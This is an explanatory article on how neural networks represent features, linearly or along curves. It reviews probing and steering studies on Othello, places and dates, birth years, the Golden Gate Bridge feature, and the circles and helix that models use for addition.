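| Black (p = 1) | Yours (m = −1) | White | α − β + γ |
| White (p = −1) | Mine (m = 1) | White | −α + β + γ |
| White (p = −1) | Yours (m = −1) | Black | −α − β + γ |

The scores in the two black rows add up to 2γ, and so do the scores in the two white rows. To read the colour, a probe would need both black scores on one side of a threshold and both white scores on the other, which would make the two sums differ. So no choice of α, β and γ works. Extra dimensions don't help unless the network uses one of them to store the colour itself, and the failure of the linear probes suggests that it doesn't.

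Two ReLUs are enough to solve the problem. The expression

ReLU(p + m) + ReLU(−p − m)

is 2 in both black rows and 0 in both white rows. Nanda's guess is that the nonlinear probe had learned something like this, extracting two linear features and combining them.

In a later, fuller study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained a single linear probe on all moves to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", and tested it on 1,000 new games. Its accuracy rose from 90.9 percent at the earliest layer to 99.6 percent at the best one. Linear probes for black, white and empty scored 62.2 to 75.0 percent, below the 77 to 80 percent that Li and colleagues had found. Nonlinear probes for the colours reached 98.7 percent, but the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" did better at every layer.

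### Changing the board by adding a vector

In his first edits, Nanda took the activation vector after the fourth layer, measured its component along the "mine" direction for one square, and reversed that component's sign. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. He considered this the weakest part of his investigation because he had tried only a few positions and had to adjust the size of the change, and in one case the layer, to get good results.

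The later study did this systematically, using the same kind of test as Li and colleagues. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", Nanda and colleagues added a scaled copy of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradual edits through the nonlinear probe. They also erased discs by adding the "empty" direction, which left an average of 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the older method. The probe's readout directions worked well for steering in this network, although a readout direction isn't generally the right vector for that purpose.

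Editing a single layer was often not enough. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information from before the edit, or may undo the change.

Some of the evidence for "mine" and "yours" doesn't depend on board probes. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. Each turn, these heads switch between odd and even positions in the move list. They would help the network work out whose disc is where, and would be hard to explain if it tracked black and white.

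The board code does not explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves sometimes appear at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common towards the end. Nearly every empty square becomes a legal move as the board fills up, so the network may be able to find legal moves without computing the complete board. But edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, leaving 0.11 errors on average instead of 1.99, so the network seems to use the board as well.

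Other networks trained on the same game give similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports linear codes for the board that, in the deeper models, generally become clearer in later layers. It also reports that linear edits at certain layers change the predicted move.

### Could any result have counted against it?

Nanda considers the case notable because the linear representation hypothesis could have failed. It led to a prediction that went against the evidence, and the prediction turned out to be right. A less favourable reading is that a linear probe failed, so supporters of the hypothesis changed the feature until a linear probe worked. If "mine" and "yours" had failed too, the supporters could have tried something else.

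In principle, such a search can always succeed. The packed code, for example, stores x and y in a single number t, and no weighted sum recovers y from it. But t itself is linearly encoded, so the code is linear if we treat t as the feature. Elhage and colleagues note that nonlinear codes can be seen as linear codes for "more exotic features".

It isn't always obvious which feature is the natural one for a network to represent. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes the gravitational force between two objects and has a neuron that stores the square of the distance between them. The neuron encodes distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and squared distance may be the more natural feature because the force depends on it. They conclude that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder".

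Lee and colleagues object that a hypothesis can't be scientific if its supporters can rescue it by redefining features after the fact, so their definition ties each claim to one model, layer, feature and dataset. Under this definition, the claim "this network linearly encodes the colour of each disc at layer six" is false, and later discoveries can't make it true. The claim that the network linearly encodes whether each disc is "mine" or "yours" at layer six must be tested separately, and it passes.

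This seems right as a rule for reporting results, though it doesn't settle how much the Othello case supports the general hypothesis. Lee and colleagues think the general question of whether the linear representation hypothesis is true is not well defined. But someone who accepted only specific claims would have had no particular reason to look for another feature after linear probes for the colours failed. The general hypothesis gave Olah a reason to expect one, even if it didn't identify which one.

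The redefinition was also far from arbitrary. It made one change to all 64 squares, swapping the labels "black" and "white" on alternate moves. Nanda got the idea from the behaviour of neurons rather than by trying out labels until a probe succeeded. Adding the new feature's direction then changed the predicted moves in the right way, which a good probe score does not guarantee. Calling t the feature in a packed code would give us no new predictions about the network. The Othello results are therefore good evidence that this network uses a linear code for the board, and modest evidence for the general hypothesis. Nanda warns that Othello is much simpler than language and that it is easy to be overconfident in extrapolating from it.

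### A feature that really was nonlinear

BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*, a 2026 competition, provides a contrasting case in which the code really was nonlinear. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, trained a small network to predict eight yes-or-no features of a short text, such as whether it mentions a food or contains a question. At one layer, the network encodes seven of the features linearly and, by design, the eighth nonlinearly. Entrants had to find the eighth feature and explain its code. BlueDot fixed the model, the layer, the features and the data in advance, much as Lee and colleagues recommend.

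For each of the eight features, one entrant trained a linear probe and a nonlinear probe (a small network with a hidden layer) on the 64 activations at that layer. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranked a random text with the feature above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. For seven features, both probes scored at least 0.995. For the eighth, whether the text mentions a country, the linear probe scored 0.487 and the nonlinear probe 0.987, so the activations contained the information but no single direction was enough to read it.

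Li and colleagues had seen the same gap between probes in Othello, where the code turned out to be linear, so the gap could not show by itself that this code was nonlinear. The "country" label might have been an exclusive-or of two features that the network encoded linearly. The entrant tested this by combining each pair of the other seven features using "and", "or" and exclusive-or. None of the 63 combinations agreed with the country label on more than 51.2 percent of the texts.

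That check covers only features for which the entrant had labels. A similar check on the colours of Othello discs would have missed the answer if nobody had thought to include whose turn it was. The entrant also found the code itself, which is more convincing evidence. It lies on the direction that the network uses for food. Texts that mention a food fall on one side of zero, and the rest fall on the opposite side. Texts that mention a country are close to zero on either side, and those that don't are further out. No single threshold can separate the texts with a country from those without, but the squared position separates them with a score of 0.976.

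## Places, dates and other magnitudes: reading a direction and pushing along it

Each feature of an Othello board or of BlueDot's texts takes only two or three values. A latitude or a year can take many values in a fixed order, so the claim that a network encodes it linearly is easier to refute. If so, a weighted sum of the activations should recover the quantity over its whole range, and pushing an activation vector twice as far along the right direction should change the model's answer by twice as much. Researchers have recovered many such quantities from language models with weighted sums. When they push activations along these directions, the model's answers usually rise or fall as expected, but by irregular amounts.

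### Reading coordinates and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for locations and dates in two families of language models, Llama-2 (7 to 70 billion parameters) and Pythia (160 million to 6.9 billion). They compiled six lists of about 20,000 to 40,000 entries each. Three were lists of places, with one list each for the world, the United States and New York City. The fourth list contained historical figures whose deaths span 3,000 years, the fifth contained songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and the sixth contained newspaper headlines from 2010 to 2020. They ran each entry through the models and recorded the residual stream at its last token.

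Their linear probe was a ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty matters because the activation vectors of the Llama-2 models have 4,096 to 8,192 dimensions, and a probe with that many weights can memorise much of its training data. They tested the probe on new entries and measured R², the share of the variance in the true values that its predictions explain.

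In the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places in the world and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, but 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure. The fit was better in larger models, and within each model it improved over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably worsened the fit.

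Gurnee and Tegmark also trained nonlinear probes with 256 ReLUs, but in the Llama-2 models these never raised R² by more than 0.02 over linear probes. In the Othello network, a nonlinear probe had read the colours of the discs far better than a linear one.

A high R² on a world map could still be misleading. Suppose a model has one direction for each country and encodes nothing more precise about location. A probe could multiply the French direction by France's average latitude, the Norwegian direction by Norway's, and so on. It would put every French town in the middle of France, which is accurate enough for a good score, even though the latitudes would come from the probe's weights and not from the model.

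To check whether probes relied on a separate direction for each country, Gurnee and Tegmark trained them with one country left out and tested them on that country. A probe that relied on such directions would have no useful weight for the missing country. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. Their error for Lyon, for example, is the share of places whose predicted positions are closer to Lyon's true position than Lyon's own predicted position is, so guessing gives 0.5.

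| Data (Llama-2-70b) | R², linear probe | R², nonlinear probe | Error, ordinary test | Error, region or period left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Deaths of historical figures | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
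| Headlines | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Leaving out a country more than doubled the error, but the error stayed far below 0.5. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the rest of the map, but not in the right place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They accept that directions for overlapping regions that cross borders could produce the same result. Leaving out a century hardly affected the predicted dates.

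Another possibility is that the model has one latitude direction for cities and a different one for lakes, and the probe adds them up. When Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole types of entity, the error for world places rose only from 0.113 to 0.147, so cities and natural landmarks seem to share most of their encoding. Songs, films and books share less, since their error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

Probes restricted to the directions of greatest variation needed far fewer directions to get the order of places and dates right than to get the values right. This again suggests that the model's own scale differs from degrees and years. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models use a mesh of reference points at several scales and encode each place as a weighted combination of nearby points. A linear probe could read latitude from such a mesh even if the model had no single direction for latitude.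 *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) fits curved feature manifolds to the same release dates and American places in Llama 2-7b. A feature can lie on a curve and still be read linearly, as x can be from points on the curve (x, x²).

None of these fits shows that the model uses what the probe reads. Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in Llama-2-7b whose activation correlated with release dates at 0.77. They gave the model prompts saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron's activation at different levels. In all three cases, this could change the decade the model predicted.

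### Pushing along a birth-year direction

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, tested more systematically how a model's answer changes when its activations are pushed along a direction. They asked questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" about 1,000 well-known people or places for each of six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. They then used partial least squares, a form of regression, to find directions in which the activations vary together with the model's own answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

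In Llama 2 13B, whose activation vectors have 5,120 entries, seven directions explained 91 percent of the variance in the stated birth years. Across models and properties, two or three directions generally gave 80 percent of the best fit, and two to six gave 95 percent. The information therefore lies in a small subspace, usually one with more than one dimension.

Heinzerling and Inui next added multiples of each direction to the activations of 100 new people or places per property. They did this in five neighbouring layers and at up to four token positions, because later layers can partly undo a change made at one point. The largest multiples, doses of 1 and −1, matched the ends of the range found in the training data. A large dose can still take an entity outside that range, because the push starts from the entity's existing position.

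The answers below are for the fifth birth-year direction, which worked best for Popper, and the first population direction, applied to the German town of Zittau.

| Dose | Popper's birth year | Population of Zittau |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 1902 | 10 million |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1.3 billion |
| 0.5 | 1964 | 7.5 billion |
| 0.7 | 1968 | 7.5 billion |
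| 1.0 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

Neither column moves in the wrong direction, and the Spearman correlation, which measures only how well two orderings agree, is 0.98 for both. But the response is far from proportional. A full push forward adds 110 years to Popper's birth year, while a full push back removes 22. The logarithm of Zittau's population also rises unevenly. The first step multiplies the population by 250, the next by 130, and all the later steps together by less than six.

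Heinzerling and Inui conclude that the activation space is monotonic in this direction but not linear. The uneven answers alone don't establish that. Between the push and the answer there are many more layers, and the model must then choose a numeral. Heinzerling and Inui themselves suggest that common numerals may attract the answers, since 1.3 billion was once the population of China and 7.5 billion that of the world. If so, the activations could encode population quite evenly and the answers would still jump. (Language models have a more elaborate code for the numbers in an addition problem, which combines a line with several circles.)

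The model's answers can also come out of order. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed the representation of Popper backwards along the first birth-year direction, the model's answer went from 1902 to 1887 and 1882, dropped to 1619, returned to 1888 and ended at 1815. Over all 100 test entities, the average Spearman correlation between dose and answer was 0.84 for birth years and 0.65 for populations.

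Pushes also changed answers they weren't aimed at. Moving people along the birth-year direction shifted their stated death years, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this shift is expected, because people born later tend to die later. The results are harder to explain that way for Llama 2 7B, where the average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that this smaller model may have a general direction from small to large, which the context turns into years, metres or inhabitants. The gap between the two correlations was considerably larger in the 13B model, so it may have more specific directions as well.

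Intervention sizes cannot be compared across models because, as Yao and colleagues point out, they depend on the scale of the activations.

### Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge

A bigger push along a birth-year direction gives a later year. The expected effect is less obvious for a feature such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has no scale of values.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's production model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. It approximates each activation vector as a weighted sum of feature directions. The weights are the features' intensities, and they can't be negative because they come out of a ReLU.

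One of these features is most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* reported that turning the feature up made the model's replies focus on the bridge. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the model began to identify itself as the bridge when the feature was set to ten times its highest natural activation.

Another feature responds to errors in computer code, and Templeton and colleagues pushed it in both directions. When they set it to three times its maximum on a correct program, the model made up an error message. When they set it to minus five times its maximum on a program with a misspelled variable, the model gave the result the program would have produced without the mistake.

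These responses differ from the answers about Popper's birth year. Pushing a year in either direction gives another year, and the model's answers about Popper were always years, however large the push. Pushing an intensity below zero only makes the feature's absence more emphatic, and a large push along the bridge feature changed what the model talked about. Lee and colleagues note a related problem, that definitions of linearity based on pairs such as "king" and "queen" don't naturally extend to the bridge feature. This is presumably because the bridge has no counterpart like the one "king" has in "queen".

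It is also harder to check whether an intensity has the right scale, because there is no correct value to compare it with, as there is for Popper's birth year. Weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature often occur on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Templeton and colleagues consider several explanations. The coefficient may measure confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example of the concept the text is. The autoencoder may also have separated the features imperfectly, or other features that aren't quite perpendicular to this one may interfere with it.

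*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes the stronger objection that Anthropic's own automated ratings classed a typical text where the feature is active as unrelated to the bridge. The post compares naming the feature after the bridge to calling water "the drowning liquid". Templeton and colleagues had argued that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, so it is reassuring that those match the label. That seems a good reason to call it a bridge feature when it is strongly active, but it gives little support to the idea that half the coefficient means half as much of the same thing.

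### Why some pushes fail

Steering is less dependable for broad behaviours than these examples might suggest. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using Llama 2-7B-Chat. The steering method averages the differences in activation vectors between paired answers, one that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. Adding this average to the model's activations as it runs should make the behaviour more likely. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that this often works on average, but that it has no effect or the opposite effect on some questions, and that some behaviours hardly respond at all.

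Braun found two geometric properties of the training activations that predict how reliable steering will be. One is how well the individual differences agree in direction. If two pairs differ by (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.9, 0.3), which has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with each. If they differ by (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.1, 0.3) and the similarity falls to 0.32, so adding the average would be a poor substitute for adding either difference. Measuring this agreement directly tests whether the behaviour corresponds to a constant offset, and behaviours that come closer to having one are easier to steer.

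The other predictor is how well positive and negative examples separate along the steering direction. If their averages are four units apart and each group has a standard deviation of one, a push of four units moves a typical negative example into the positive group. If the standard deviation is four, the groups overlap heavily, and the same push moves an example by only one standard deviation.

Braun also built steering vectors with seven kinds of prompt. The vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt tended to be hard to steer with the others. How hard a behaviour is to steer therefore seems to depend mostly on the behaviour itself rather than the wording of the training data. Since different directions can work about equally well, a successful push doesn't identify a unique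 direction.

Braun concludes that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates a nonlinear code. This is plausible, but the predictors are consistent with other explanations. The differences would also point in different directions if a set of questions mixed several behaviours, each with a good direction of its own, or if the paired answers differed in irrelevant ways.

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, assume that the codes are curved and try to follow the curve. Steering in a straight line can push the activation vector off it. If the codes lie on the curve (x, x²), for example, the midpoint of the straight line from x = 0 to x = 2 is (1, 2), but the code for x = 1 is (1, 1). Later layers may have had no training on vectors like (1, 2).

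Their method describes each activation vector by products of up to two or three of its entries, finds the main directions of variation in that larger description, and takes a straight step there. It then converts the result approximately back into an activation vector and restores whatever the description left out. A straight step in the larger description can be curved in the original space, and its length and direction can vary with the starting point.

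In artificial data on a sphere, straight and curved steering performed about equally when the sphere was large. On small spheres, straight steering pushed the points far from the surface, and on the smallest, curved steering stayed about three times closer to it. This is expected from the geometry, since some steps were many times longer than the sphere's radius.

Raval and colleagues also tried to measure curvature in real activations. They estimated the length of the shortest path that follows the shape of the data between two points, and divided it by the straight-line distance. Opposite points on a circle give a ratio of π/2, or about 1.57, while a flat space should give 1. They found many ratios well above 1 for concepts such as power-seeking and self-awareness.

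These ratios are weaker evidence of curvature than they appear. Raval and colleagues measured straight-line distance in an autoencoder's compressed space but path length in the space of activations it decodes to, so a flat decoder that stretched everything threefold would give a ratio of 3. Their path-length estimate also lengthens paths through regions where separately trained autoencoders disagree.

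The steering results are more direct, but mixed. Raval and colleagues tested four behaviours and four traits of tone on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. Curved steering did better in ten of the sixteen comparisons, straight steering did better in five, and the two tied in one. On Phi, curved steering raised the probability of choosing the "corrigible" answer, which accepts human correction, by 93 percentage points, compared with 2 for straight steering. On Llama, straight steering did slightly better on the same task, at 21 points to 17. It also did far better at making the model rude, gaining 86 out of 100 to curved steering's 26.

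A straight push sometimes works better than a curved one and sometimes worse, and nobody can yet reliably predict which. The behaviours and traits in both studies are more like intensities than specific values such as a year, so it is still unknown whether a curved path would have moved Popper's birth year forward more evenly.

### Random networks can pass a probe

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) questions whether a linear probe's good fit shows that a network represents a quantity linearly. If a network computes enough varied functions of its input, even random ones, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth quantity.

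They demonstrated this with a pair of numbers between −1 and 1, which they turned into 256 random waves and fed to a small ReLU network. Even with random, untrained weights, a width of about 100 units was enough for a linear probe to recover both numbers almost perfectly.

They propose three further tests. The first reverses the prediction and measures how much of the variance of the whole activation vector the known quantities explain. At a width of 1,024, the quantities explained 99 percent for a network trained to report the two numbers with a penalty on large weights, 78 percent for one trained without the penalty, and about 20 percent for a random one. The probe fit was close to perfect in all three networks. The other tests check whether the largest directions of variation are linear functions of the quantities, and whether a probe fitted under one condition still works under another.

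Kutluozen and colleagues applied these tests to DINOv3, an image model, using computer-drawn scenes of four people and two animals. A linear probe explained 88 percent of the variance in the figures' positions, but the positions explained only 18 percent of the variance in the activations, compared with 2 percent in an untrained copy of the network. When they fitted a probe to scenes in one drawing style and tested it on another, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65. For the untrained copy, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. Training evidently led the network to encode positions in a form that partly survives a change of style. In larger versions of DINOv3, the probes fit better, but positions explained a smaller share of the variance in the activations.

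Kutluozen and colleagues set a much stricter standard than the definition of linear encoding given for the toy network. That network's activation vector is (1, 2) + x·(1, 0) + y·(1, 1). If the year x and the war intensity y vary independently, each with a variance of 1, the first entry has a variance of 2 and the second a variance of 1. The year explains one third of the total, although the network encodes it linearly and a probe reads it without error. In a large model with thousands of other features, the year's share would be tiny. A low score therefore means that a quantity doesn't dominate the activations, and hardly anyone would expect latitude to dominate those of a language model. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that a quantity encoded faithfully along a curve also gets a low score.

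The argument about random networks applies differently to names than to pictures. A random network can pass on the position of a figure because it is already in the pixels, but the letters of "Los Angeles" don't contain the city's latitude, apart from hints such as the language of the name. If a probe finds the latitude of places that it wasn't trained on, the model must have learned something about where they are. The objection still applies to the further claim that the model keeps latitude on an axis of its own, because a weighted sum might also be able to read latitude from knowledge stored in some other form.

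### One count, several directions

A direction that works for one kind of input may fail for another. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this with numbers in 46 image models, using pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres. Within each kind, they matched every picture of "two" with a similar picture of "three" and subtracted one activation vector from the other. They then measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the average difference for the same kind of picture, and did the same with the averages for other kinds.

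Every model had a direction from two to three that was statistically distinguishable from chance within a single kind of picture, such as dots or handwritten digits. Between kinds, only 47 percent of the comparisons were distinguishable from chance. In one image classifier, the similarity was 0.45 to 0.59 within a kind and at most 0.05 between kinds, so the model encodes the step from two dots to three dots in a very different direction from the step from a handwritten 2 to a handwritten 3.

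Models trained to match images with captions did better. In CLIP, one such model, all the similarities between kinds were distinguishable from chance, but they ranged only from 0.08 to 0.29, and even 0.29 corresponds to an angle of 73 degrees. In SigLIP, a later model of the same type, the highest similarity was 0.54, between dots and spheres. Models with more consistent directions within each kind also tended to have more consistent directions between kinds, and in those models a direction found on one kind of picture separated two from three more accurately on another. Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that separate codes for the same concept may gradually merge as models improve, but they don't claim to have shown the cause.

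The contrast between kinds of concept supports this. Comparisons between kinds of picture, such as photographs and sketches, exceeded chance in 99 percent of cases for the difference between a dog and a horse, and in 95 percent for age. Dogs have the same shape in a photograph as in a sketch, while three fingers and a handwritten 3 share no visible feature.

The results cover only the step from two to three, and the pairs were only approximately matched. A linear code for number would also require the step from three to four to be the same vector. But the study shows why a probe needs to be tested on types of input it wasn't trained on. A probe trained on all four kinds of picture together might have learned four directions and added them up, a possibility that Gurnee and Tegmark tried to exclude for cities and lakes.

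### What a fit and a monotonic response establish

It might seem that the better a probe reads a quantity, the better a push along its direction should work. Heinzerling and Inui's results suggest otherwise. Elevation had by far the worst fit of their six properties, with an R² of 0.43, but the stated elevations followed the pushes very consistently, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88. Longitude had an R² of at least 0.79 and a correlation of only 0.55. (Longitude does wrap around at 180 degrees, but that affects few places.)

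The two tests can disagree because a probe works only if the quantity accounts for the naturally occurring differences between activation vectors, while a push works only if the later layers respond to one particular change. In the toy network, for example, the second number is needed to read the year but not to change it. Similarly, a model's answers about elevation might be hard to predict from a few directions but still change reliably when the activations are pushed along one of them.

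A good fit on new examples therefore shows that a weighted sum of that model's activations recovers the quantity, to a certain accuracy, on that kind of input. For facts that the input doesn't contain, such as the latitude of a named city, it also shows that training put the information in the model. It doesn't show whether the model uses that weighted sum, or whether equal differences in the quantity correspond to equal shifts of the activation vector. Testing the probe on countries or types of picture left out of its training data makes a good fit more convincing, because it removes some of the ways the probe could have supplied the structure itself.

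A monotonic response shows that something along the direction influences the answer, and which way, so it is better evidence than a probe that the model uses the information. But it depends only on order. If later layers read the year x, a push that added x³ instead of x would still produce later and later years, and so would a push along a general direction from small to large numbers. To support the equation h = b + x·v for a birth year, the same push would have to move the answers for someone born in 1850 and someone born in 1950 by about the same number of years, forwards or backwards, and leave unrelated answers alone. The answer for Popper moved 110 years one way and 22 the other, which falls well short of that, though some of the unevenness may come from the way the model turns its activations into words.

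## Numbers in addition: a line and several circles together

Arithmetic needs a code that gets every digit right as well as the rough size. A birth year that is off by one is still a good estimate, but 37 + 58 = 94 is an error. Researchers first worked out such a code in a very small network, which uses circles, and then found that large language models combine several circles with a line.

### Adding by turning

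In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37, the remainder when 150 is divided by 113. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest, and only began to get the others right after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

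The trained network places each number on five circles. Adding 1 to a number rotates it by 14/113 of a full turn on one circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. To add two numbers, the network adds their angles on each circle by multiplying their cosines and sines.

A weighted sum can't replace these products, so the network needs a nonlinear step. If each angle is either 0 or 180 degrees, the cosine of their sum is 1 when the angles are equal and −1 when they differ. This is the same exclusive-or pattern that the linear probes failed to capture for black and white discs in Othello.

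A transformer can form products in its attention heads and its neurons. An attention head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, which can depend on one of the numbers. Neurons can approximate products by approximating squares, because pq = ¼[(p + q)² − (p − q)²]. Nanda and colleagues found that two of the four attention heads and most of the neurons closely approximate sums of products of sines and cosines. Along the directions that the output layer uses, the cosines and sines of the summed angles explain 93 to 98 percent of the variance in the neurons' activations.

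The network then scores each possible answer by taking the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum on each circle and adding up the cosines. A single circle would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. An answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998 on the first circle, because 8 steps of 14/113 of a turn are just short of a full turn. If the five circles count equally, this wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

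Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is strong evidence that the network adds in this way. Later researchers named the method the "Clock" algorithm. They also found that other training settings can lead to different mechanisms for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts.

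Networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use a much messier code, with every frequency present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the code becomes simple if we order the numbers by their discrete logarithms, the exponents that produce them from a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplication thus becomes addition on a circle. As in Othello, the code looked complicated because researchers had analysed it using the wrong feature.

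### A helix in large models

Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so it isn't obvious that a language model would use circles for it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. All three treat each of these numbers as a single token. GPT-J (6B) got 80.5 percent of the sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent.

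In GPT-J, the direction of greatest variation between the numbers' activation vectors is roughly a straight line from 0 to 99. A Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern down into waves, also found strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two by modelling the activation vector for a number a as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The bracket holds nine numbers, and the matrix C assigns each its own direction. A line and one circle together trace a helix, like a coiled spring, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole shape a generalised helix. They included period 100 partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

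They tested the fit by patching. They ran the model on a sum such as a′ + b, replaced the activation vector at a′ with the fitted vector for a, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer to a + b. These are the average increases in GPT-J at the best layer for each method:

| Replacement for the activation vector | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| The real vector for a | 8.34 |
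| Helix: a line and four circles | 7.21 |
| Four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| Nine directions of greatest variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a with nine terms | 3.09 |

Patching in the helix achieved 86 percent of the effect of patching in the real vector. When Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to 80 percent of the numbers and patched with the rest, it still beat the directions of greatest variation. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit anything. Removing the helix's directions from the activation vector damaged addition about as much as removing the entire vector. These results are good evidence that GPT-J uses the helix to add.

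Leaving out the line lowers the effect only from 7.21 to 6.83, but this doesn't show that the model can do without a number's rough size. The period-100 circle already provides the rough size of numbers below 100. Over that range, its sine wave alone accounts for about 61 percent of the variance of a.

The helix is also an incomplete account of how GPT-J encodes numbers. For multiplying by 1.5, patching with the helix had an effect of 5.16, compared with 6.65 for the nine directions of greatest variation. The helix did worse on integer division by 5 and on solving x − a = 0 too. The line breaks sharply at 100, which suggests that numbers from 100 upwards have a separate representation.

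Lee and colleagues list the helix as a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis. Whether it is one depends on what "linear" means. A weighted sum can recover the number, because one of the nine terms is a itself, and the whole code lies in a space of at most nine dimensions. But adding 1 doesn't shift the code by a constant offset, because the change around each circle depends on the starting angle. The number therefore isn't represented as a fixed direction times a coefficient, although each of the nine terms is.

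### Working out 37 + 58

| Part of the code | 37 | 58 | Sum | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle of period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd |
| Circle of period 5 | 144° | 216° | 360° = 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| Circle of period 10 | 252° | 288° | 540° = 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Circle of period 100 | 133.2° | 208.8° | 342° | 95 |
| Line | 37 | 58 | 95 | About 95 |

Using several circles helps because activations are noisy. With perfect precision, the period-100 circle alone would give the last two digits, and there would be no need to carry. But an error of 10 degrees is 2.8 units on the period-100 circle and only 0.28 on the period-10 circle. If the answer is 95, the period-100 circle narrows it to between 92 and 98, and the period-10 circle shows that it ends in 5, which leaves only 95.

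The line is needed for sums above 99 because all four periods divide 100, so 95 and 195 occupy the same point on every circle. The line can distinguish 37 + 58 from 97 + 98 even if it is off by several units. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) took the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that encoded the sum 14 in a question about months and patched it into an addition problem. This raised the probability of 114 as well as 14. They suggest that the model doesn't represent hundreds when it reasons about months, because the sums are always small.

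The circles can also explain models' mistakes. Suppose GPT-J scores answers as the small network does, with its four circles counting equally. The right answer, 95, scores 4, while 94 scores only 1.1, mainly because it has the wrong parity. But 85 scores 3.8, because it matches 95 on every circle except the largest. We should therefore expect errors of 10 to be more common than errors of 1.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that when GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 46 percent of cases and 10 too high in 28 percent. This pattern matches the model's scores for possible answers, which rise and fall with a period of 10 and are slightly higher for smaller numbers. A failure to carry does not seem to explain the answers that were 10 too low, because they were no more likely than others to involve a carry.

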